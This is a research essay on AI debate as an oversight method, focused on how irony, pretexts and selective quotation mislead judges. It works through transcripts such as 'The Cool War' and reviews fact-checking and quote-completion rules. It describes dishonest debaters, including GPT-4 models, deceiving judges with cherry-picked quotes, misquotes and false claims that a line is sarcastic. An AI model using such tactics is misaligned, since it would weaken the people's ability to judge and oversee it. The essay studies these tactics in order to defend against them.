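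The most common cause in debates is a fault that better debaters could correct. Khan and colleagues report that the story often contained a line that clearly supported the right answer or disproved a claim by the dishonest debater, but the honest debater did not quote it. Honest debaters also wasted space by repeating quotes, which better debaters could avoid too. For a joke like Mara's, the useful line is easy to find because it is next to the remark.

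It would be harder to fix the 26% of wrong debate verdicts in which quotes could not easily show the right answer. Some cases of irony fall into this group. If readers know that a character is joking only because he has joked on every page, no single passage proves it, and the honest debater would need several quotes to show the habit. Metaphors that run through a whole story pose the same problem.

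These percentages also rest on few cases, especially in the study by Michael and colleagues. They collected 154 human debates, of which about 25 (16%) ended in wrong verdicts. The 46% of those errors attributed to poor use of evidence amounts to only 11 or 12 debates. Even if a researcher labelled every figurative quote in them, the sample would be too small to give a reliable rate.

### Quotes without arguments

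To find out how much the quotes contribute, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4 Turbo both argued and judged.

Accuracy fell without quotes, because those arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. Khan and colleagues conclude that free-form argument of any kind helps the dishonest side. They kept the arguments in their other experiments because people find that format more natural to read.

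This result seems to count against the worry about misleading quotes. If bare quotes often misled the judge, the judge should have done worse without the explanations. The likely reason this did not happen is that a story usually contains more lines that support the right answer than lines that support the wrong one. A dishonest debater therefore has fewer quotes to choose from and has to explain why they matter. Without the explanation, many of those quotes look irrelevant.

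A figurative line is an exception because it can support the wrong answer without any explanation. For example, "I'd trust my life to it" suggests on its own that Mara trusted the pump. The average result does not show how the judge handled such lines or whether the debaters used any.

Whether an honest debater could rebut a misleading quote with other quotes alone depends on the figure of speech. In Mara's case, quoting "The pump had failed three times since breakfast" would provide most of the rebuttal. In Grice's reference letter, the damaging fact is what the teacher did not write, so the honest debater would have to point out the omission in an argument.

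The stories are in the public domain, so they may have been in the model judges' training data. Khan and colleagues' model judges could not answer from the question alone (their accuracy was 48%), but an exact line from a story might help a model recall the rest of it. A human judge who had never seen the story might benefit less from bare quotes.

### Four attempts at "The Cool War"

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of four sessions on the same question, which show how well one misleading line worked under different conditions. The question is about "The Cool War", a spy farce in which Pashkov, a Russian agent, visits two Cuban agents in Stockholm. He tells them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," and then sells them ammunition. The judge had to decide whether he sold it because he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans or because he wanted a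 scapegoat. The second answer is correct, since Pashkov pockets one of the Cubans' invoices during the visit and later leaves it in a stolen car to incriminate them.

Pashkov's line is a pretext for the sale. It is not ironic, because he wants the Cubans to believe it, and it may even be true, since a Russian spy in the Cold War might well favour trouble near the United States. A judge who takes it as his real reason makes much the same mistake as one who takes Mara at her word, because both assume that a character's remark reveals what the character thinks.

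| Session | Side or sides argued | Rounds | Judge's final confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | Both | 3 | 99% |
| Human consultancy | Wrong answer | 11 | 40% |
| GPT-4 debate | Both | 7 | 65% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | Right answer | 3 | 99% |

In the human debate, the dishonest debater quoted the line in the opening statement, and the judge moved from even odds to 70% for the wrong answer. The honest debater responded by quoting what happened afterwards, and never argued that Pashkov was insincere. The Cubans, now under arrest, complained that "a fat little Russian" had framed them, and Pashkov had dropped their invoice on the front seat of the stolen car. The judge also pressed the dishonest debater for more of the conversation with the Cubans. The extra text showed Pashkov pocketing the invoice, which supported the honest debater's case.

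The judge in the human consultancy never learned about the car. The consultant repeatedly quoted the conversation with the Cubans and included the pocketed invoice, but left out what Pashkov did with it. When the judge asked what evidence an opponent would use, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not their complaint that a Russian had framed them. Later the judge asked for Pashkov's own thoughts. The consultant replied that the evidence could hardly be more explicit than Pashkov "literally telling the cubans" his reason, and the judge conceded. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

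This judge had some evidence about Pashkov's character. In one quoted passage, somebody asks him whether he is "playing one of your jokes", and in another his superior complains of his "deviousness" and "levity". Knowing a speaker's habits can help a reader recognise that a remark is not sincere. These passages might have made the judge doubt Pashkov's stated motive, but the judge could not have learned his real one from them.

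Outside the certified quotes, the consultant also misquoted an order about the Cubans. In the story, the order is to "Give the Cubans enough to expect more" and keep them in town. The consultant wrote only "Give the Cubans enough", which removed the suggestion that Pashkov was stringing them along. The certified quotes around it were accurate, so the judge had no particular reason to notice the change.

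More text from the same conversation would not have settled the question, because the invoice reaches the car about 1,700 words and punctuation marks after Pashkov's line, and the Cubans' complaint comes about 3,800 after it. But in the pump scene, the explanation is in the sentence before the joke. A judge who asks to see the surrounding lines will therefore catch only some misleading quotes.

The GPT-4 debate was much less informative than the human one. Both debaters quoted Pashkov's line for opposite conclusions, and it appeared in 12 of their 14 speeches. The honest model argued that the line could describe a diversion that served Pashkov's own plans, while the dishonest model said it plainly stated his purpose. The judge started at 60% for the right answer on a hunch, then stayed at even odds for five rounds despite asking the debaters to explain why their interpretations differed.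 Both models also quoted the discovery of the stolen car and the invoice, but the judge gave up, writing "circular at this point", and finished at 65%.

This is probably the most useful of the four sessions for thinking about irony. Once both sides quote the same words and offer rival readings, repeating the words adds nothing. The human debater broke the deadlock with a fact that was hard to reconcile with the literal reading. If a debater only insisted that Mara was joking, the judge would be in the same position as the judge in the GPT-4 debate. Quoting the passage about the spare tank would give the judge evidence to reason from.

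The GPT-4 consultant had the right answer and convinced the judge, but never quoted the evidence about the invoice. It used Pashkov's line to support the scapegoat theory and then cited other deceptions in the plot. The correct verdict therefore mainly shows that the judge trusted a consultant who happened to be honest, and is only weak evidence that the judge understood the line.

As Pashkov leaves, he also makes what reads like an actual joke, talking of retiring Latin American dictators to Siberia and adding, "More gold in Siberia than in Las Vegas." Both the dishonest human debater and the dishonest human consultant quoted this as evidence of an alliance against the United States. The honest debater did not challenge it, and neither judge asked whether Pashkov was serious. The quote did no harm in the debate because the evidence about the invoice was strong enough on its own. An honest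 debater with little space may do better to prove the right answer than to explain every figurative line the opponent quotes.

Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts because the human debate succeeded where the human consultancy failed. The transcripts show how an opponent can expose a pretext, but not how often opponents do so.

### Metaphors, scare quotes and jokes in other debates

Another transcript in the same collection comes closer to a figurative quote that supports a wrong answer. In "The Avenger", Robert, a man bred for pure logic, has killed a scientist named Peter. The judge had to decide whether Robert felt emotional about the killing or cold logic had won him over completely. The dishonest debater, arguing for cold logic, quoted Robert's statement that "something inside me was dead, like the machinery". The honest debater quoted a line from the same passage about "an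 emptiness", and another about a tear running down Robert's cheek.

Taken at face value, "dead inside" means having no feelings, but people also say it when they are grieving, and "an emptiness" could describe the same state. So the two debaters used similar metaphors, a few lines apart, as evidence for opposite answers. The tear was the best evidence because it did not depend on a figurative reading.

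The judge stopped after one round and chose the wrong answer with 70% confidence. The metaphor may not have caused this, since the judge complained mainly that the honest debater's case was weak and relied on the beginning of the story. But the question was about the opening scene, so that was the right place to look. With another round, the honest debater could have pointed this out and explained why a man who felt dead inside might also be crying.

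A debate about the story "Stalemate in Space" depended partly on the scare quotes around one word. Evelyn, a spy, has filled her mind with false memories to fool Perat, an enemy officer who can read thoughts. The honest debater, arguing that she had succeeded, quoted a sentence in which Perat is amused at her "lie" to one of his subordinates. The word is in scare quotes because the deception Perat has seen in her mind is itself a false memory. The judge missed this at first and thought that Evelyn had fooled only the subordinate.

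In the next round, the honest debater corrected the literal reading by explaining the quotation marks and quoting the list of false memories. The judge wrote that the opening argument now made more sense, and went from 35% to 75% confidence in the right answer. Khan and colleagues' quote check ignores punctuation, so a debater could have dropped the scare quotes around "lie" without failing the check.

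The honest debater later lost after falsely claiming that another woman had carried out a killing in the story. The opponent exposed the false claim, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer. By then the debate was about which side to believe, and the earlier explanation no longer helped.

Credibility also decided the debate on "Jupiter's Joke", where the judge had to say what the title meant. According to the right answer, the joke is that a court sends the hero, Casey, to face scorpion-like creatures that everybody thinks are deadly but that turn out to be less dangerous. The honest debater eventually called this "literary irony", a mismatch between what Casey expects and what he finds. The irony is in the events rather than in anything a character says, so it isn't stated in any line of the story. The judge, who had caught the honest debater in a factual mistake, complained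 that neither side had proved there was a joke and chose the wrong answer with 90% confidence.

A similar demand for proof worked well in the debate on "Cosmic Yo-Yo". A character named Starre says that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The honest debater quoted this as the reason she could claim an asteroid. The dishonest debater falsely replied that Starre was lying to avoid an unwanted marriage. The judge asked for evidence that she was lying, received none, and chose the right answer with 99% confidence. A dishonest debater could also falsely say that a quote is sarcastic.

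A judge who requires textual evidence that a quote is insincere will resist a debater who dismisses every inconvenient quote as a joke or a lie. But the same judge may reject an honest debater who correctly identifies irony but can't cite a line that states it. The irony in the pump scene would probably meet this standard, because the debater can cite the breakdowns as evidence, but irony that depends on a whole plot or on what an author leaves unsaid might not.

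Sometimes the story states that a character is lying. In "Volpla", the narrator tells his son that he has given some laboratory animals to a university "for further study", then adds, "I lied." A debater who quoted this sentence kept those last two words. If the debater had left them out, the quote would have passed the same check and looked like an honest answer. The omission would have made little difference in this debate, because the question already included the fact that the narrator lied to his son.

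In three of these five debates, the judge ended up at least 70% sure of the wrong verdict. That fraction doesn't measure how often figurative quotes mislead judges. Michael and colleagues selected "The Avenger" and "Stalemate in Space" to illustrate other errors (a judge who stops too early and an honest debater who lies). The other three came from a random sample of five human debates, but no dishonest debater won any of them by passing off a character's joke as sincere.

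### Checking facts and checking objections

A small experiment from April 2026 found that a few fact-checks can make a judge's verdicts worse. The experimenter generated detailed descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge could not read the descriptions, but could ask another model whether the text supported a statement. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

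The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. A judge as large as the debaters and a much smaller one each judged the same debates, with different numbers of questions allowed.

| Questions allowed | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | not tested |

With the larger judge, the dishonest debater won about 30 debates instead of 6, an increase from 1.9% to 9.4%. The experimenter read the debates in which checking had changed a right verdict to a wrong one and found two main causes.

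About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the honest debater said something true or nearly true. The judge asked about it, the fact-checker said "no", and the judge lost confidence in the honest side. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but did not mention whether anyone disputed this. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed".

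The smaller judge more often made the opposite mistake, which accounted for about 80% of its new errors. It picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and treated that as a reason to believe the whole argument.

The experiment did not test quotes or figurative language, so its percentages do not apply here, but the two mistakes carry over more readily. If a judge asked whether the story supports the statement that Mara said "I'd trust my life to it", a fact-checker would correctly say "yes". Like the verified tag, that answer confirms only that she said the words, and a judge could read too much into it. If the judge asked whether the text says that Mara was joking, a literal fact-checker would say "not addressed", or perhaps "no", because the narrator never says so. The honest debater would then seem to have invented the joke. A better question would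 be whether the pump had failed before she spoke, but a judge would have to suspect irony to think of asking it.

The dishonest debater's win rate fell again with more questions, and the larger judge made no mistakes with 20 questions. That result comes from only 39 debates, and two mistakes would have put its error rate above 5%. Still, it suggests that checking statements is risky only when the judge checks a few in isolation, and the same may be true of quotes.

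*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) examined how a judge responds to an objection. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only the proposer's defence.

Debate raised macro F1 by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no real difference in the other two. It worked only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges checked much less once a critic was present. For example, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts.

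In one failure, a critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge could have traced the code, but it incorrectly claimed that the program handled zero as a special case and rejected the objection.

A judge who sees only quotes from a story faces a harder version of this problem. If a critic objects that Mara is joking, the judge cannot check the story and must wait for a debater to quote the breakdowns. An honest debater should therefore make the objection as easy to check as possible. The debater can quote the previous sentence, about the pump having failed three times, so that the judge has a quote and a simple inference to check rather than having to take the debater's word that Mara is being sarcastic. The honest human debater in "The Cool War" did this with the invoice.

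Elasky and colleagues also found that later rebuttals added nothing. In the three pairs that benefited, verdicts based on the critic's first message agreed with those based on the full debate 94–99% of the time. Their judges could see the whole problem from the start, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also lists as a difference from earlier experiments. The finding probably transfers badly to debates where the text is hidden from the judge, because each round can reveal new evidence. In the human debate on "The Cool War", for example, the judge favoured the wrong answer after the first round and was almost certain of the right one after the third.

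More rounds of debate do not always help when the judge cannot see the text, either. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 Turbo became markedly less accurate after the second. Extra rounds seem useful when a debater brings new quotes, as the human debaters did, and much less useful when the debaters repeat themselves.

Other recent experiments are less relevant to figurative quotes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged debates about COVID-19 claims with 70.1% accuracy, and models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. These judges could draw on what they already knew or believed about the pandemic, but a judge of an unfamiliar story has no prior knowledge about whether Mara's pump works.

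*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' accuracy before and after a debate. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). If it is real, some model judges can be argued out of a correct answer. A model that correctly suspected a quote was a joke might abandon that reading after a confident argument for the literal one, even if the debater offered no new quote.

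## Quoting rules that preserve or reveal the intended meaning

In "The Cool War", Pashkov's line stopped being persuasive because the honest debater thought to quote what happened to the invoice. A different quoting rule could show the judge some context even when neither debater thinks to quote it, or let the judge or the opponent demand it. No experiment seems to have compared such rules on figurative quotes, so the evidence comes from debate transcripts and from related fields such as fact-checking and the law of evidence.

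Most of these rules use up some of the characters allowed for quotes. Michael and colleagues let each debater write 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be certified quotes. They chose these limits after pilot debates in which people did not always fill a longer turn and sometimes struggled to make a coherent case in a shorter one. The table shows how many characters Mara's remark would take up under several rules.

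| Rule | What the judge would see | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare quote | I'd trust my life to it | 23 |
| Rewritten to stand alone | Mara would trust her life to the pump. | 38 |
| Verdict from a model | Not meant literally: I'd trust my life to it | 44 |
| Speaker and addressee | Mara, to a companion: I'd trust my life to it | 45 |
| Whole sentence | "I'd trust my life to it," Mara said, strapping on the spare tank. | 66 |
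| Whole sentence and the one before | The full pump passage | 115 |

Even the full passage takes up less than half of one debater's quoting limit for a turn. In the human debates, the two debaters together quoted an average of 362 new characters per round out of a possible 500, so the extra 92 characters would often have fit.

### Showing more of the text automatically

The easiest change is to make the quote check compare punctuation. The program in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) ignores differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes, but requires other punctuation to match. It would reject "A fine friend." as a quote from "A fine friend?". A debater could still end the quote just before the question mark, because "A fine friend" is an exact match. Extending every quote to the end of its sentence would prevent this.

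A more generous rule would also show the sentences before and after the quote. This works for the Mara example, and it would include narration such as "she said drily" in the next sentence. If the program also marked where a text begins and ends, it could even reveal what Grice's reference letter implies, because the judge would see that the teacher had written nothing else.

A rule requiring debaters to quote the sentences on either side would not have helped with Pashkov. "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" comes between "Deliver what, senor?" and "May I sit down?" A dishonest debater could look for lines like this, where the adjacent sentences don't reveal the intended meaning. The rule would also fail to reveal irony that depends on a character's habits.

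Showing the sentences before and after each quote would roughly triple the text that judges saw, from 3.5% of the story to about 10%, if every quote were a full sentence with neighbours of the same length. If the added sentences counted towards a debater's quote limit, honest debaters would have to use some of their limit on context that often adds nothing. If they didn't count, a debater could choose a quote just to show the judge a useful line next to it. More text can also distract a judge, as it may have distracted the models in the German television study.

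### Letting the judge ask for more

Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions in which participants reviewed debates that had gone wrong. Much of the advice was for judges in consultancies, where no opposing debater can supply missing context. The advice is to identify quotes that need expanding by their position in the story, and to ask for passages from parts the consultant has not covered, even passages chosen at random. Judges can also describe how the other answer might be true, which makes the consultant look for evidence against it. Asking for evidence for the other side is less reliable, because a dishonest consultant can say there is none. With AI debaters, the advice includes asking for the text around quotes they have already given.

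The human debate on "The Cool War" shows that such a request is useful but weak when the debater controls the answer. The judge asked the dishonest debater for the whole stretch of conversation that included Pashkov's line and the start of the sale. The debater quoted a different part of the scene. When the judge asked again, the debater replied that the stretch was 429 "words" (evidently characters) and the limit was 250, then quoted as much as would fit, including the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice. A more careful debater might have used the limit as an excuse to leave that sentence out. If the program supplied the requested text, the debater could not stall or choose which part to show.

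An extension usually uses up a round as well as text. Judges lost 0.05 points for each extra round. The researchers calculated that a judge who was 90% confident would still gain from continuing if that confidence rose by just two percentage points. Even so, judges often stopped too early, perhaps because another round also took time and effort.

Judges can demand context for any figure of speech, but only if they suspect that a quote needs it. A remark such as "He was a little intoxicated" gives them little reason to ask. Judges can request random passages without suspecting anything, but a consultant's limit of 500 characters per turn covers less than 2% of an average story. The judge in the "Cool War" consultancy asked for the first and last 500 characters. The ending included the complaint about Pashkov's "deviousness" but did not include the reason he sold the ammunition. A dishonest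 debater could also waste the judge's rounds by making a harmless quote look suspicious.

### Giving the opponent a right to complete the quote

An opponent can already explain in ordinary argument what a quote leaves out. The explanation uses none of the 250 characters, and it can cover evidence that no single passage contains, such as a character's habit of joking. But the judge can't verify it, and a dishonest debater can invent context just as easily. In the "Cool War" consultancy, the consultant copied long stretches of dialogue into the unverified text until the judge refused to accept any more. A judge might do the same to an honest debater who relied on unverified text.

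A separate allowance of certified text, usable only to complete the other side's quotes, would avoid this problem. American law gives parties in court a similar right, called the rule of completeness. Since 1975, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 has let a party answer a partial statement by demanding that the court also hear the rest of it, or a related statement, if fairness requires considering them together. *Two Rules of Completeness* (Bouck, 2025) gives the official example of a defendant who admits owning the murder weapon but adds that he sold it months earlier. If the prosecutor introduces only the admission, the defence can insist on the rest.

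The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) adopted an amendment, effective 1 December 2023, that extended the rule to unrecorded statements. The amendment also stopped parties from excluding the missing part of a statement as hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it says. Some courts had let a party introduce a misleading excerpt and then block the correction as hearsay. The drafting committee reasoned that a party who misleads the court this way gives up the right to object.

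The rule lets the opponent interrupt so that the jury gets the correction along with the excerpt. Debate could benefit from the same timing. Michael and colleagues' debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, so nobody can answer a misleading quote in one until the next round, and some judges stop before then.

The right only covers correcting a false impression of the statement. Evidence that merely contradicts the excerpt does not qualify, so a defendant who denied guilt before confessing cannot automatically add the denial. Debate would need a similar limit, or debaters could use any opposing quote as an excuse to add evidence. The pump's breakdowns should qualify, because they change what the judge thinks Mara meant. It is less clear whether the Cubans' complaint that a Russian had framed them qualifies. It casts doubt on Pashkov's stated motive but doesn't change what he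 wanted the Cubans to believe, so a strict court might call it a contradiction.

Courts also disagree about how much context to add. Bouck contrasts a narrow standard, which admits only what is needed to explain the excerpt, with a broad one, which admits wider context, and argues for the broad one. In *United States v. Williston*, the prosecutor played parts of a recorded interview in which a murder suspect's expressions seemed unnatural and remorseless. Applying the narrow standard, an appeals court upheld the decision to leave out parts in which he cried. The case resembles the problem of lost tone because the dispute was about how the man seemed to feel as well as what he said. The trial judge had offered to play the whole recording, but the defence declined because it contained other damaging statements.

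The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore argued that a quotation should include a whole thought, whatever its length, and accepted that no fixed test could easily identify one. Adding one sentence on each side of a quotation is such a test. A program can apply it easily, but it will often cut a thought short.

The comparison with debate fails mainly over who decides what fairness requires. A trial judge can examine the whole document or recording before ruling, but a debate judge cannot read the story, so somebody else would have to rule on each request or the judge would have to grant them all. A court also has no fixed character limit. And the person quoted in court can sometimes explain the words, while nobody can call Mara as a witness. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey*, the defence questioned a pilot's widower about selected parts of his own letter. The trial court stopped him from explaining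 the letter's main conclusion, and the Supreme Court later ruled that his explanation was admissible.

Courts' long experience with the rule does not show that it makes verdicts more accurate. The drafting committee argued from fairness and inconsistent court decisions in its 2021 report, which the Colorado Supreme Court (2025) circulated to its own evidence committee. The report gave no figures on how completion affects juries.

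### Labelling the speaker, the listener and the place

Judges in Michael and colleagues' study already saw numbers showing each certified quote's position in the story, and a side panel listed the quotes in story order. In the "Cool War" debate, the honest debater argued that the conversation with the Cubans came before their arrest, and the judge could confirm this from the numbers. This order supported the claim that Pashkov had set them up.

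Adding the speaker and the listener would use about 22 characters of the budget for Mara's line, or none if labels were exempt. The listener matters because the same words could be a joke to a crewmate but a lie to a buyer. A label would also show whether a character or the narrator is speaking. It would not show that the pump had failed, so a judge could still take the remark as sincere. For hyperbole and metaphor, a label would help mainly when the judge also knew how that character usually talks.

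In the "Cool War" consultancy, the judge spent a round asking whether the speaker was the real Pashkov or the American colonel who had taken on his appearance. A label naming the speaker could have made that round unnecessary. But the characters are still arguing about which man is which at the end of the story, so labeling a late line might settle a question that the story leaves open.

Debaters should not write the speaker labels themselves. "Mara, the ship's safety officer" is accurate if that is her job, but it makes her praise sound like an expert opinion. Limiting labels to the speaker's name and the quote's position in the text would prevent this, though a program would still need to identify the speakers correctly. No debate experiment seems to have measured whether speaker labels help.

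### Rewriting the sentence to stand alone

A model could put the missing information into the quoted sentence instead of adding text around it. In *Decontextualization* (2021), Choi, Palomaki and colleagues defined this task as rewriting a sentence so that readers can interpret it out of context, while preserving its meaning. They collected examples from Wikipedia and trained models on them. Wikipedia articles contain little sarcasm, so the models probably learned little about preserving it.

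Under that definition, a good rewrite of an ironic remark should keep the irony, but the practical instructions in two papers don't mention tone. *Get the gist?* (2023), which gave language models only a few examples, describes the task as resolving references such as "it" and filling in omitted words. *FaithLens* (2025) prompts for the smallest possible revision, and its examples replace "it" with "poetry" and "this state" with "the state of nature".

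They would probably turn Mara's line into "Mara would trust her life to the pump," which is clearer than the original but more misleading. The bare quote at least sounds like it could be a joke, whereas the rewrite reads like a report of her opinion.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires the model to use context, when it can, to choose between a sentence's possible meanings, which ought to help with irony. If several reasonable meanings remain, the model must answer "Cannot be decontextualized", which is a useful safeguard. However, an earlier step keeps only the verifiable information in the sentence, so it could remove the exaggerated wording that hints at a joke, or discard a rhetorical question altogether.

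Rewriting a quote should work best when it is unclear what a word refers to, and it could help with a metaphor if the model replaced the image with its meaning. For irony, the model would have to write something like "Mara joked that she would trust her life to the pump", and a word-for-word check can't verify that interpretation. If debaters wrote the rewrites, a dishonest debater could state the wrong reading. A neutral model would be safer, and the judge should see the original words alongside its version.

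*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that people's judgements of whether a sentence has enough context are subjective and inconsistent, and proposes measuring how the wording affects the fact-checker's verdict. To test whether a rewritten quote has lost something important, a debate experiment could similarly give one group of judges the rewritten quote and another the full scene, then compare their answers. If "Mara would trust her life to the pump" led the first group to the wrong answer, the rewrite would have failed, even if it was clear.

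### Asking a model that has read the source

A model with access to the story could check whether a quote keeps its original meaning. The closest established research concerns news headlines. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) addresses "contextomized" quotes, which are taken out of context in a way that changes the speaker's intended meaning. In one example, a financial expert warned that the country might end up like Greece if it did not protect its finances. The headline quoted the expert as saying that a Greek-style debt crisis was on the horizon, which turned a conditional warning into a prediction.

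The dataset contains 1,600 Korean news articles, 814 with a contextomized headline quote and 786 with one that changed the wording but kept the meaning. Two trained journalism students labelled them. On a shared set of 200 articles, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.93, compared with 0.23 for annotators looking for sarcasm in the forum posts. The students had weeks of practice, but comparing two statements is probably also easier than judging one speaker's attitude.

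Song and colleagues trained a model to represent quotes as lists of numbers, so that quotes with similar meanings have similar numbers. The model learned from 69,020 unlabelled articles to place a headline quote near its closest match in the article and away from other quotes. A classifier then compared the headline quote with that match. It reached an F-score of 0.77, compared with 0.754 for BERT, an older language model that was also trained on the task. Many of its false alarms were headlines that fairly combined two quotes into one.

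These scores do not show that the method could detect a joke. The researchers excluded every article whose headline quote was identical to one in the text, because a simple string comparison could find those cases. But every verified quote in a debate is identical to its source. The classifier also compares quotes only with other quotes, so it would find a perfect match for Mara's line without checking the narrator's sentence about the breakdowns.

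More recent work gives the checker more of the source but mostly studies claims about a text, not exact quotes. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning made models better at detecting mismatches between cited information and its source, and compared three ways of including the cited work's full text. For part of the dataset in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), annotators began with an accurate citation, distorted it, and recorded the type of distortion and why it was wrong. A similar dataset for debate could pair each figurative quote with the passage that reveals its meaning.

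In a much larger study, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten AI systems that search the web, using GPT-4o-mini to compare each citing sentence with the page it cited. The model classified 30.6% of the citations as misrepresenting their sources. Its classifications agreed well with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.788 and 0.879 across the study's five classification tasks. The scoring scheme covers some errors close to misleading quotation, such as dropping an important qualification, but most citations were either fully supported or fabricated. The result suggests that a small model can check factual support when it has the source, but provides little evidence about whether the model would notice sarcasm.

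*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a system that does more than match quotes. An auditor model must confirm that it checked the context and that the quotes cover the whole claim, and it must agree with the proposing model about what the quotes show. Ordinary code enforces these conditions, and the system gives no verdict if no finding passes. However, the code cannot guarantee that the auditor checked the context carefully. The system also accepts only direct or numerical inferences, so a debate that copied this rule might reject the inference from three breakdowns to a joke.

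An alternative in a debate is to ask a model directly whether the speaker meant the quote literally. The answer would be very short and could cover any figure of speech, including irony that depends on a whole story. Its reliability would depend on how common figurative quotes were. Suppose the model were right 93% of the time on both literal and figurative quotes, close to o3's score on the short sarcasm stories. Its "not literal" verdicts would be right 77% of the time if one quote in five were figurative, but only 12% of the time if one in a hundred were.

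A correct verdict could also mislead the judge. Pashkov wanted the Cubans to take his words at face value, so a model could correctly classify them as literal. The judge might then treat the line as proof of his motive. A dishonest debater could look for lies and pretexts that would pass this test, much as the "yes" answers in the fact-checking experiment sometimes supported a bad argument.

A more basic objection is also that debate is meant for cases in which the judge has no trustworthy expert to ask. If a model can read the story and reliably tell whether Mara was joking, the judge could skip the debate and ask it whether she trusted the pump. Using the model in a debate makes sense only if people can trust it with a narrower task than answering the question.

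Finding the relevant passage may be such a task. The model could return the passage that would most change how a reader understands the quote, and leave the interpretation to the judge. For Mara, that would be the 48-character sentence about the pump's three failures. The program could verify the passage word for word, and the debaters could argue about what it shows. A poor choice would waste some of the quote budget and might still mislead the judge, but it would not give the judge an official ruling that the remark was sincere.
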